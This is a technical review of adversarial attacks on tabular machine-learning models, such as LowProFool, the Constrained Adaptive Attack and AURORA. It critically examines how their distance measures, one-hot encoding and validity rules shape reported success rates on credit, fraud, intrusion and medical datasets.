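| Default Credit Card | LowProFool | 85.6% | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| | DeepFool | 99.6% | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | LowProFool | 96.8% | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| | DeepFool | 100% | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | LowProFool | 94.4% | 0.124 | 0.014 |
| | DeepFool | 99.6% | 0.107 | 0.024 |

FGSM did much worse. It succeeded on 58.8% of the Default Credit Card records, 19.2% of the German Credit records and none of the others, and its perturbations were far larger.

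LowProFool and DeepFool each did better on the distance they were designed to minimise. LowProFool's weighted distances were 20% to 60% lower than DeepFool's, but its unweighted distances were about 1.7 times as large on average. A lower weighted distance makes a change harder to notice only if the weights match what experts look at, and no expert examined the records. The distances were also sometimes large. On Australian Credit, the average weighted perturbation was about four times the distance from an applicant to the nearest other applicant.

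Later tests were less favourable. In 2024, He and colleagues ran LowProFool on two medical datasets that contain only numeric features. It fooled the models about as often as DeepFool did, but they judged its changes the easiest to notice of the three minimal-distance attacks they tested. This is partly because their measures didn't use LowProFool's weights. It is harder to explain this way why, in two records used to predict diabetes, LowProFool raised the patient's glucose from below 90 to 199, just under the threshold of 200 that indicates the disease. A doctor checking for diabetes would surely look at glucose. He and colleagues also set λ to 0.5, a third of the default in the software they ran, which may have contributed.

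*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) required altered records to obey rules that link features. In a loan table, the monthly payment must match the amount, the interest rate and the length of the loan. LowProFool only clips each feature to its own range, so it can easily break such rules. Across 20 combinations of dataset and neural network, it produced 3 valid adversarial examples and left accuracy unchanged in 19 of them. One of the datasets came from Lending Club, where Ballet and colleagues had reported a success rate of 94.4%. The networks differed and Simonetto and colleagues also imposed an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many of the original successes may have been records that could not exist.

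### Why LowProFool leaves out categories

Ballet and colleagues dropped every unordered categorical feature and treated the remaining discrete features as continuous. Dropping those features could remove many of a table's columns. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) counts 13 of the 20 features in German Credit as categorical, although some of those have a natural order.

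Both the distance and its weights require numeric features. The distance is computed from δ, which is a list of differences. The weights are based on Pearson correlation, which compares each value with the feature's average, and a categorical feature such as occupation has no average.

Label encoding would make it possible to compute an average, but the weight would then depend on how the categories are numbered. Suppose, as before, that 3% of teachers, 4% of nurses, 8% of carpenters and 13% of drivers default, and that each occupation has the same number of applicants.

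| Numbering from 1 to 4 | Correlation with default |
|---|---|
| Carpenter, nurse, teacher, driver | 0.06 |
| Carpenter, driver, nurse, teacher | −0.11 |
| Teacher, driver, carpenter, nurse | −0.01 |

Before scaling, the alphabetical numbering in the second row gives occupation about 12 times the weight that the numbering in the third row does. With the third row's numbering, LowProFool would treat occupation as a feature that loan officers hardly check.

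One-hot encoding avoids this problem, because each column holds only 0s and 1s and has its own correlation with default. The weights would be about 0.07 for nurse, 0.09 for teacher, 0.02 for carpenter and 0.14 for driver. However, the resulting distances make little sense. Switching from nurse to teacher would have a weighted ℓ2 length of 0.11, and switching from nurse to carpenter a length of 0.07, even though nurses and teachers have nearly the same default rate and carpenters default twice as often as nurses. The carpenter column gets a low weight because carpenters default at close to the 7% average for all applicants, and the weight doesn't depend on how similar they are to nurses.

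### Fields that fraud investigators check

LowProFool combines how much a field matters to the model with whether a person checks that field. Cartella and colleagues at Sony separated the two. They adapted the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. ZOO uses the model's scores to search for a small perturbation, adjusting a few coordinates at a time. None of the three attacks needs the model's gradients, so they also work on decision-tree models.

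Cartella and colleagues first had to correct the attacks' definition of success. Fraud is rare, so fraud models tend to give low risk scores, and companies often block transactions that score well below 0.5. The library's attacks used a threshold of 0.5, so they stopped at records that the real system would still have blocked. The team gave all three attacks the real threshold and wrote a new loss function for ZOO that reaches its minimum only once the score is low enough to pass.

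Their custom norm multiplies each feature's change by a weight before applying a norm such as ℓ2. If v is the feature's importance to the model, the weight is

- α + βv for a field that people check
- β(1 − v) for a field that they don't

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. Taking both as 0.5, a checked field gets a weight of 0.95 if its importance is 0.9, and 0.55 if its importance is 0.1. For an unchecked field, the weights are 0.05 and 0.45. The cheapest fields to change are therefore those that strongly affect the model but that nobody checks. If such a field had an importance of 1, its weight would be 0 and the attack could change it by any amount at no cost.

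They also listed the fields an attacker could edit and held the rest at their original values. During the attack, they corrected each candidate record by rounding integer fields, replacing negative values with 0 where only positive ones made sense, and setting Booleans to 0 or 1.

For categorical fields, they used one-hot encoding with the same repair step as AURORA. The 20 features of German Credit became 61 columns. Unlike LowProFool, these attacks could therefore switch categories. In one example, ZOO changed only the category for the applicant's checking account status. The risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192, and the model accepted the application.

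The norm still doesn't distinguish a small category switch from a large one. If every column of a field has the same weight c, every switch within that field has an ℓ2 length of c√2. Weighting the columns by different importances would make some switches longer than others, but the lengths would depend on how much the model uses each column, as they did with correlations.

In the main experiment, Cartella and colleagues treated rejected loan applications as frauds and attacked 82 that the model had correctly rejected. They assumed that investigators would check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount, and that attackers could not edit age, credit history, personal status and sex, or other debtors and guarantors. The unmodified attacks never succeeded. With the correct threshold, all three succeeded every time, even as the researchers added the other restrictions. The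 table shows how many checked fields each attack altered in total across all the applications.

| Attack | Ordinary norm | Custom norm | Custom norm and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The 100% success rate is not very surprising for Boundary and HopSkipJump, because both start from a record that the model accepts and have no limit on distance. The custom norm cut the number of altered checked fields per application by 64% for Boundary, from about 7 to fewer than 3, but by only 16% each for HopSkipJump and ZOO. The choice of attack mattered more than the norm, since ZOO with an ordinary norm altered fewer checked fields than Boundary or HopSkipJump did with the custom one.

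The repair rules also made a large difference. Without them, 87.0% of the values HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic, compared with 47.6% for Boundary and 1.6% for ZOO.

Cartella and colleagues then attacked a real production system, which they didn't identify. They built altered transactions against a substitute model and submitted 44 of them. The system gave 35 a lower risk score than the original and automatically accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%). This shows that the attack could work on a deployed system, but the sample is small, and the experiment can't show whether the custom norm helped because it included no comparison with an ordinary norm.

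The 6 accepted transactions also bypassed human review, so it made no difference which of their fields an investigator would have checked. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *FRAUD-RLA* that attacks on credit card fraud detection shouldn't aim to be imperceptible at all. Their reason is that people see only the few transactions the system marks as suspicious, so a fraudster who gets past the automatic checks has already succeeded. This seems right for card payments, but weights for human attention could still matter where a person reviews every application, as might happen with large loans.

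### Correlation and expert attention

In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack that uses a learned numeric space, and they criticised LowProFool. They objected that it discards categorical features, which is true. They also called the ℓ2 norm misleading when features have very different scales. That objection looks weaker because the distances Ballet and colleagues reported are mostly below 1, which suggests that they had rescaled the features. Mathov and colleagues also argued that correlation with the outcome "improperly modeled" an expert's knowledge, but they didn't test this claim.

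They were probably right. Suppose the youngest and oldest applicants default equally often, and those in between default less. The correlation between age and default can then be zero, which would let LowProFool change an applicant's age without adding to the perturbation's weighted norm. But a loan officer would probably notice if a 25-year-old claimed to be 70. Officers may also check a field because applicants often lie about it or because a payslip can confirm it, and correlation with default doesn't measure either of these things.

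A single weight for each feature also can't change from one applicant to another. Itzhakev (2024) gives the example of a loan dataset in which a high credit score strongly correlates with approval, while approval for people with low scores depends on other factors, such as income or debt. A loan officer might therefore examine income much more closely for applicants with low scores.

Still, correlation may be a reasonable first guess, since experienced officers presumably learn which fields predict default. Ballet and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and said other definitions were possible. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses it unless users supply their own weights. The criticism therefore applies to one choice of weights rather than weighted norms in general.

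Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tabular data with human judgements. These measures include the custom norm of Cartella and colleagues, who assumed which fields would be checked. The obvious test would be to show loan officers altered applications and record which changes they notice.

A bank can also change what its staff look at. In *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2018), who all later worked on LowProFool, proposed showing a human expert the features critical to the model's decision on a particular application. If a bank adopted their proposal and an applicant changed the number of dependants because officers usually ignore it, the system might highlight that field.

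## Image attacks on one-hot encoded tables

Ballet and colleagues designed LowProFool for tables, but researchers more often run image attacks on one-hot encoded tables. Two projects have tested such attacks. TabAttackBench compares five attacks on four measures, while AURORA, the tool with the repair step, measures changes with a distance that treats numeric and categorical features separately. In both projects, the results depend heavily on how the measures handle one-hot columns.

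### TabAttackBench

He and colleagues tested FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on eleven datasets. Eight contain only numeric features. The other three, Adult, Electricity and COMPAS (a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend), also contain categorical features. On each dataset they trained four models: logistic regression (a linear model), a plain neural network, TabTransformer and FTTransformer. The last two adapt the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to tables.

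| Dataset | Numeric features | Categorical features | One-hot columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 8 | 99 |
| COMPAS | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Electricity | 7 | 1 | 7 |

FGSM, BIM and PGD work within an ℓ∞ budget, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for a small ℓ2 distance. He et al. tried budgets from 0.01 to 1 and noted where each attack's success rate stopped rising. For the ℓ∞ attacks on the three neural networks, the rate stopped rising at 0.1 on Electricity but between 0.3 and 1 on Adult. On Adult's plain network, all three attacks needed a budget of 1 to reach that point. A budget of 1 allows any change to any scaled feature, so their success on that network is little evidence about small perturbations.

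A larger budget doesn't always help an attack. BIM's success rate against FTTransformer fell at high budgets on several datasets, in one case from 100% to about 40%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the drop had to come from BIM's search. When He and colleagues shortened BIM's steps and doubled their number to 20, the success rate stayed high.

### The four measures

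The benchmark's four measures are proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. A lower value on each is supposed to mean a less noticeable change.

- Proximity is the average ℓ2 distance between altered records and their originals.
- Sparsity is the ℓ0 distance, counted over the encoded columns. Dividing it by the number of columns gives the sparsity rate. The name is confusing, because a high sparsity rate means that the attack changed many columns.
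- Deviation describes how unusual an altered record is compared with the dataset. The benchmark reports it as an outlier rate, the share of altered records that a statistical test marks as unlike the original data.
- Sensitivity divides the change in each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, then adds up the results. A change therefore counts for more in a feature whose values vary little.

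The nurse's loan application shows how differently these measures treat categories. It has seven columns: one each for income, dependants and home ownership, and four for occupation. Suppose the standard deviation of income is $20,000, or 0.1 after scaling.

| Edit | Proximity | Columns changed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $20,000 | 0.1 | 1 of 7 | 1 |
| Nurse becomes teacher | 1.41 | 2 of 7 | 0 |

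The change of occupation is 14 times as large as the change of income when measured by proximity. Sensitivity covers only numeric features, so the change of occupation adds nothing to it. An attack that switched every category in a record and left the numbers alone would get a perfect sensitivity score.

Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. If μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, the squared distance of a record x is

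(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a numeric feature that is uncorrelated with the others, this measure adds the square of the number of standard deviations between its value and the average. A record counts as an outlier if its total exceeds a chi-squared cutoff that depends on the number of columns.

The one-hot columns for a feature always add up to 1, so Σ in this formula has no ordinary inverse. A common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the data never vary. It would assign zero distance to raising all four of the nurse's occupation entries by the same amount, even though the result is not a valid code. Another option is to add a small constant to the variances, which gives the same invalid change a very large distance.

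For valid records, the pseudo-inverse gives a simple result. If a share p of applicants has a given occupation, and occupation is uncorrelated with the other features, that occupation adds

1/p − 1

to the squared distance. Suppose 40% of applicants are nurses, 40% are teachers, 19% are carpenters and 1% are drivers. Being a nurse or a teacher adds 1.5, while being a driver adds 99. A nurse who claims to be a teacher looks no more unusual than before, but one who claims to be a driver looks far more so. A driver who claims to be a nurse looks *less* unusual than the truthful application did.

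Deviation is therefore the only one of the four measures that can give two category switches different sizes. It helps spot strange records, but it doesn't measure how far an attack has moved a record, and honest applications from drivers may already count as outliers.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on these two datasets, but nearly all of their altered records were outliers. The ranges below cover the four models.

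| Attack | ℓ2 distance on Adult | Outlier rate on Adult | Outlier rate on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | 0.64–4.42 | Near 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.30–0.41 | 20–46% | 22–51% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00–0.13 | 14–34% | 6–9% |

He and colleagues conclude that attacks based on ℓ2 produce more realistic records. This seems right for DeepFool, but the Carlini-Wagner figures partly reflect failed attacks. An average distance of 0.00 means that the attack barely changed the records, which makes them inconspicuous. In their 2024 study, He and colleagues found that successful examples from the minimal-distance attacks tended to lie further from the originals than unsuccessful ones, so averaging over both favours an attack that often fails.

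On the three neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner changed 0–1% of the one-hot columns in Adult and COMPAS and, in most cases, 72–99% of the numeric ones. In an example from German Credit, such an attack raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, lengthens its term from 24 to 31.3 months and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6, while every category shown stays the same. He and colleagues describe these changes as "minor yet realistic", although the loan nearly doubles.

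The 2024 study showed that DeepFool does sometimes switch categories. In one COMPAS record, it changed a defendant's race from Caucasian to Native American, age from 80 to 18 and number of earlier offences from 0 to 38, but left the separate age-group field at above 45. Proximity, sparsity and sensitivity can't be used to detect the conflict between the two age fields because they treat each column independently. Deviation may reflect the conflict because it uses the correlations between columns.

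The journal version of the benchmark also combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score. It scales each to the range from 0 to 1 and takes the harmonic mean:

4 / (1/proximity + 1/sparsity + 1/deviation + 1/sensitivity)

The preprint justifies the harmonic mean by saying that it is sensitive to low values, so a weakness on any one measure affects the result. But low values are good here, so one good score can produce a low mean even when the other three are bad.

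One-hot encoding makes this worse. Suppose an attack on Adult changes all six numeric features but no categorical ones, and gets the worst possible value of 1 on the other three measures. Its sparsity rate is 6 out of 105 columns, or about 0.06, and its overall score is 0.20. If sparsity counted the 14 original features instead, the rate would be 0.43 and the score 0.75. The attack looks subtle in the first case mainly because the encoded table has many columns it didn't change.

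### PGD and the one-hot columns

PGD appeared to be the exception among the five attacks, changing about 50% of the one-hot columns on every model and mixed-type dataset. He and colleagues suggest that its projection step helps it navigate the categories, but many of the records it produced must have been invalid. Switching a category changes two columns, so switching all eight categorical features in Adult would change only 16 of 99 one-hot columns, or 16%. On COMPAS the limit is 16 of 50, or 32%. FGSM and BIM must also have produced many invalid records on logistic regression, where they changed 40–52% of the one-hot columns.

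Projection is also an unlikely explanation, because BIM stays within the same ℓ∞ budget and changed almost no one-hot columns on the neural networks. The main difference between BIM and PGD is that PGD starts from a random point.

If PGD's random start draws each column's change uniformly from −ε to ε and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, an entry of 0 can only rise and an entry of 1 can only fall. About half of the columns would then change, which matches the 50% in the benchmark. If the networks also returned no gradient for the one-hot columns, FGSM and BIM would change nothing, and PGD would keep only its random changes.

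The distances fit this explanation too. Clipping cancels half of the random changes, so the average squared change per column is ε²/6. Over 99 columns, the random start alone would produce an ℓ2 distance of about

ε√(99/6) = 4.06ε

The table compares this estimate, and the equivalent for COMPAS's 50 columns, with the largest distances He and colleagues reported for PGD. The budgets are those at which PGD's success rate stopped rising.

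| Dataset and model | Budget | Estimated distance from the random start | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, plain neural network | 1 | 4.06 | 4.42 |
| Adult, FTTransformer | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| COMPAS, FTTransformer | 1 | 2.89 | 3.14 |

The estimates leave out changes to the numeric features, which could easily account for the rest. If this is correct, most of PGD's distance was random noise in the one-hot columns, and PGD was no better than the other attacks at finding useful category switches.

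The budgets in the table are inferred. He and colleagues say they gave PGD a standard budget of 0.3 for these comparisons, but changing all 105 columns of Adult by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 0.3√105, or about 3.07, so the 4.42 must come from a larger budget. They attribute the 4.42 to the plain neural network in the preprint of the benchmark, but to logistic regression in the journal version. The preprint is more likely to be right, since PGD's success rate levelled off at a budget of 1 on the network and at 0.3 on logistic regression.

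In a separate paper, He and colleagues stress that a category switch has a large, fixed ℓ2 length. This could explain why an attack that must produce valid records tends to change numeric features. The explanation is less convincing for attacks that are allowed to leave one-hot entries at fractions, since changing such an entry by 0.1 adds no more to the ℓ2 distance than changing income by 0.1.

### Encodings in earlier attacks

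He and colleagues also surveyed how six earlier papers handled categorical features. One, by Chernikova and Oprea, presented FENCE, an attack framework for security data in which features depend on one another. Another, by Zhou and colleagues, proposed a defence that divides continuous features into ranges.

| Paper | Treatment of features | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ballet and colleagues | Drop categorical features | p-norm and weighted p-norm |
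| Cartella and colleagues | One-hot encoding | ℓ2 |
| Mathov and colleagues | Label encoding | ℓ2 |
| Chernikova and Oprea | One-hot encoding | ℓ2 |
| Kireev and colleagues | Divide continuous features into ranges | Cost function |
| Zhou and colleagues | Divide continuous features into ranges | ℓ1 |

The survey is imprecise. Its table lists a distance for Mathov and colleagues, but its text states that they specified none, and the entry for Cartella and colleagues omits the weights that made their norm different. The survey still shows how common the p-norm is, since the only exception is the cost function used by Kireev and colleagues.

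In their experiments, He and colleagues found that one-hot encoding strongly affected sparsity. They suggest that the extra columns may dilute perturbations and make effective attacks harder to find. At least part of the effect comes from counting encoded columns instead of original features. Changing all six numeric features in the Adult dataset alters 43% of the original features but only 6% of the encoded columns. Researchers could avoid this discrepancy by counting each categorical feature once, whichever encoding the model uses.

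For future work, He and colleagues recommend trying label encoding for ordinal features, learned embeddings for the others, and distances designed for mixed-type data, such as Gower's coefficient.

A better distance measure would not be enough if the altered records broke other rules. A literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), notes that even a minimal perturbation is implausible when it violates the logical or business rules that an expert expects a record to follow. AURORA partly accounts for these rules by lowering an attack's score when the altered records are invalid or too far from the originals.

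### AURORA's distance

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on network traffic. Their CatBoost model, which is built from decision trees, used two numeric features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). It classified 99.74% of the traffic correctly. The attacks altered 1,000 records, 263 of harmless traffic and 737 of intrusions.

AURORA adjusts an attack's results in five steps:

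1. It measures the distance between each altered record and its original. This is the Euclidean distance over the scaled numeric features plus the Hamming distance over the one-hot columns. A category switch therefore adds 2.
2. It sets a threshold T = 2C + M, where C is the number of categorical features and M is the sum of the absolute medians of the scaled numeric features.
3. If the distance is above the threshold, it adds a penalty of C × T/10 for each violation of the one-hot rules, such as a feature with two active categories.
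4. It converts the excess distance x into a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 if there is no excess, 1 − 0.9x/T if the excess is at most T, and T/(20x − 10T) if it is larger.
5. It multiplies the attack's misclassification rate by this factor. Here, the misclassification rate is the share of records for which the model's prediction changed.

In this experiment, C was 2 and T was about 4.03 for most attacks, so the penalty for each violation was about 0.81. The table gives the factor for several distances, including any penalties.

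| Distance | What it corresponds to | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One category switched | 1 |
| 4 | Both categories switched | 1 |
| 6 | About 1.5 times the threshold | 0.56 |
| 8.06 | Twice the threshold | 0.1 |
| 147.22 | Unrepaired HopSkipJump | 0.0014 |

The last row accounts for AURORA's most striking result. Unrepaired HopSkipJump's misclassification rate drops from 81.8% to 0.12% when multiplied by 0.0014, while the repaired version's rate stayed at 42.9%.

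### Testing the threshold

The repaired version lost no credit because its median distance was 4.0, just below its threshold of 4.05. An attack reaches a distance of 4.0 by switching both categories and barely changing the numeric values. AURORA therefore gave full credit to records in which every categorical feature had changed.

The formula's 2C term allows exactly one switch for every categorical feature. On Adult, an attack could switch the category in all eight of these features, including occupation, race and marital status, for a distance of 16. The threshold would be at least 16, so the attack would receive no penalty.

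Valid records can hardly exceed the threshold in any other way. If the numeric features are scaled from 0 to 1 and stay within that range, changing two of them can add at most √2, or about 1.41, to the distance. A network record with one switched category could then have a distance of at most 3.41. Only a record with both categories switched could exceed the threshold. The two switches alone would not exceed it, but an additional numeric change of a few hundredths would.

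A slightly different threshold would greatly change the results. If AURORA allowed one category switch instead of two, the threshold for repaired HopSkipJump would be 2.05. The attack's factor would drop to 0.14, and its adjusted misclassification rate would drop from 42.9% to about 6%. Silva and colleagues don't give a reason for allowing every category to switch, and it is hard to think of one that would apply to most tables.

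The threshold can also let invalid records through because, as Silva and colleagues describe it, the penalty for invalid codes applies only to records already above the threshold. Suppose an attack changes only a one-hot code, from (0, 1, 0) to (0.3, 0.7, 0). Two columns differ, so the distance is 2, and the record keeps its full weight even though the code matches no category. In practice, the unrepaired attacks moved records so far that this made little difference.

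A smaller problem is that AURORA computes the medians only from records that an attack altered successfully, so two attacks on the same data can face different thresholds. In the experiment, the thresholds for successful attacks ranged from 4.02 to 4.07, but the gap could be larger in a table with many numeric features.

### Robustness scores with and without repair

Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. They subtract the average of three percentages from 100: the adjusted success rate of targeted attacks, the adjusted misclassification rate, and the relative loss of accuracy. The standard score averages over all attacks, while the worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each goal.

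| Attacks | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| With repair | 65 | 13 |
| Without repair | 83 | 73 |

Silva and colleagues present the second row as a warning that unsuitable attacks can make a model look robust. The warning is reasonable, but repair explains only part of the difference. The first row also includes A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, which the second row leaves out. A2PM was by far the most effective attack in the experiment:

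| Untargeted attack | Median distance | Predictions changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 0.17 seconds |
| HopSkipJump with repair | 4.0 | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| Boundary Attack with repair | 2.0 | 9.4% | 422 seconds |
| ZOO with repair | 0.0 | 0% | 2 seconds |

A2PM changed more than twice as many predictions as HopSkipJump at about half the distance. When used to disguise intrusions as harmless traffic, it succeeded for 84.5% of them. With only the other three attacks included, the standard score is about 82 and the worst-case score about 56, so repair alone barely changes the standard score. Most of the drop to 65 and 13 comes from adding A2PM, which was built for tables.

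The scores without repair also have a floor, because AURORA adjusts two of the three percentages for distance but not the loss of accuracy. If an attack used only wildly invalid records, the two adjusted percentages would be close to 0 even if the attack fooled the model every time. The score could then not fall much below 67, and any score above 60 counts as robust on AURORA's scale.

Repair makes each one-hot code valid, but the whole record can still be implausible. After repair, HopSkipJump's records included connection states that appeared in none of the 1,000 originals. Under AURORA, switching to one of these states has the same length as switching to the most common state, whereas TabAttackBench's deviation measure would rate it as far more unusual. Repair also handles the protocol and the connection state separately, so it could pair UDP, a connectionless protocol, with a state that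 records a connection reset. Silva and colleagues list handling such dependencies between features as future work, along with enforcing validity at every step of an attack instead of only at the end.

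## The Constrained Adaptive Attack and its distance budget

A loan record can hold a valid value in every column and still be impossible, for example if it lists seven open accounts but only five accounts in total. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024, accounts for such constraints between columns. It runs a fast gradient attack first, then a slower evolutionary search on the records where the gradient attack failed. Both use an ordinary ℓ2 budget, which in the main experiments was probably too small to let any category change.

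### Rules that relate features

CAA accepts four kinds of rule, which specify the features an attacker can't change, the bounds of each feature, the type of each feature, and the relations between features. The relations can combine arithmetic and comparisons using "and" and "or". In LCLD, a dataset of Lending Club loans, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.

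Other relations come from how a company builds its features. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) gives the example of a bank that summarises a customer's past transactions, where the smallest amount should be below the average. An attack that breaks such a rule can fail even if it fools the model. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which a monitoring system quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection.

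CAA converts each relation into a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it:

- For a = b, the penalty is |a − b|.
- For a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b).
- For two rules joined by "and", it is the sum of their penalties.
- For two rules joined by "or", it is the smaller of their penalties.

A record with a term of 50 months, 7 open accounts and 5 accounts in total gets a penalty of min(14, 10) + 2 = 12.

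Rules can also cover categories through their one-hot columns. If a bank required every driver to hold a licence, the rule would be "driver = 0 or licence = 1". Such a rule determines whether a switch is allowed, but not how large it is. A nurse with a licence could become a teacher or a driver without penalty, so the p-norm still determines the size of both switches.

### The gradient part

The gradient part, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), raises the model's loss while lowering the penalties:

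L′(x) = L(f(x), y) − (sum of the penalties)

An earlier attack, CPGD, used the same objective but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. It succeeded on 132 records in the 2024 experiments. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 others.

CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Move the record in the direction of the gradient of L′, with a step size that starts at 2ε.
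2. Project the result back into the budget. If the perturbation has length 0.8 and ε is 0.5, this multiplies every change by 0.625.
3. Combine 75% of this move with 25% of the previous iteration's move, and project again.
4. Repair the record.
5. Save the record if its L′ is the highest so far.

At certain checkpoints, CAPGD also halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best value hasn't improved since. With the standard ten iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 3 and 5 and then at nearly every iteration.

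The repair step handles rules that set one feature equal to an expression. Suppose the nurse asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest per month, which gives a monthly payment of $332. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000, repair sets the payment to $299. Without repair, CAPGD did worse on LCLD but about equally well on the other datasets. One LCLD model, TabNet, classified 30.4% of the attacked records correctly without repair and 6.3% with it.

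Repair doesn't enforce inequalities, so only the penalties address them. It's less clear how repair treats categories, because Simonetto and colleagues write that the step preserves feature types, but their pseudocode contains only the rule for equalities.

Because repair comes after projection, it can push a record outside the budget. The next iteration's projection corrects this, and CAA checks the final record again. An attack counts as successful only if the model misclassifies the record, the record obeys every rule and its distance is within the budget ε.

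### The evolutionary search

If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA runs MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. MOEVA keeps a population of about 200 altered versions of the record and produces 100 new ones in each of 100 generations. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, list its three objectives, all of which it tries to minimise:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct class
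- the distance from the original record
- the sum of the penalties

MOEVA also works on decision-tree models. But its objectives conflict, and it may replace a record that fools the model with one that is closer to the original but doesn't. Simonetto and colleagues think this explains why a longer search sometimes did worse. When they raised the number of generations from 100 to 1,000 for one LCLD model, the model's accuracy on attacked records rose from 7.9% to 10.5%. With a population ten times as large, MOEVA's success rate no longer fell as the search continued, but the search took 3.4 times as long.

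### Results with a budget of 0.5

Simonetto and colleagues used four datasets and set ε to 0.5 in ℓ2 for all of them.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Predict loan defaults | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WIDS | Predict deaths in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

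The evaluation of the Constrained Adaptive Attack uses five neural networks trained on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention. RLN learns how strongly to regularise each of its weights, STG learns which features to use, and VIME first trains on unlabelled records.

The attacks started only from records in the class the model is supposed to detect, such as phishing addresses or loans that ended in default. Robust accuracy is the share of these records that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a correct classification. The table gives averages over the five models.

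| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| LCLD | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |
| CTU | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| WIDS | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% |

CAPGD and MOEVA partly make up for each other's failures, and running CAPGD first made CAA up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

CAPGD never succeeded on CTU, apparently because of the dataset's rules. Two rules, each involving 90 features, require one total of packet counts to equal another. Since neither side is a single feature, the repair step skips these rules, and either one alone stopped CAPGD completely. Large numbers of inequalities also hindered it. Against VIME, CAPGD always succeeded when the only rules were the 34 that limit packets to 1,500 bytes. When Simonetto and colleagues instead kept half of the 324 rules that order pairs of traffic statistics,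 VIME's robust accuracy was 93.2%.

Some of the apparent robustness on CTU came from stopping the search early. When the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0% and VIME's from 40.8% to 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%.

### Whether a category switch fits

Simonetto and colleagues chose ℓ2 because they considered it "suitable for both numerical and categorical features". They one-hot encoded the categorical features in LCLD, which gave the models 47 inputs, but they don't state how they scaled the new columns. TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation for their code, lists a scaler among the attack's inputs but doesn't explain how the scaler treats categories. The size of a switch between categories therefore has to be calculated for each plausible scaling.

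| Treatment of categories | Length of a switch in ℓ2 | Fits within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot columns of 0s and 1s | 1.41 | No |
| One-hot columns divided by their standard deviations | At least 2.83 | No |
| Integer codes for k categories, rescaled to 0–1 | At least 1/(k − 1) | For neighbouring codes, if k is 3 or more |

The second row follows because a column of 0s and 1s has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Dividing by it makes each of the two changed entries move by at least 2, so the total distance is at least √8. The third row, label encoding, is unlikely to apply because the researchers describe one-hot encoding. A one-hot switch would fit within the budget only if the two possible values in each column were at most 0.35 apart.

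The attack therefore probably couldn't switch any category. MOEVA could produce a switch, but the final check would reject it. If CAPGD repairs categories by keeping the largest one-hot entry, it couldn't produce one at all, because that takes a perturbation above 0.71.

The budget also rules out some numeric changes. After rescaling to the range 0 to 1, a loan term of 36 months becomes 0 and one of 60 months becomes 1, so changing the term moves the input a distance of 1, as does changing any Boolean feature. Within this budget, the nurse from the earlier example could add $100,000 to the stated income, but couldn't claim to be a teacher or a homeowner.

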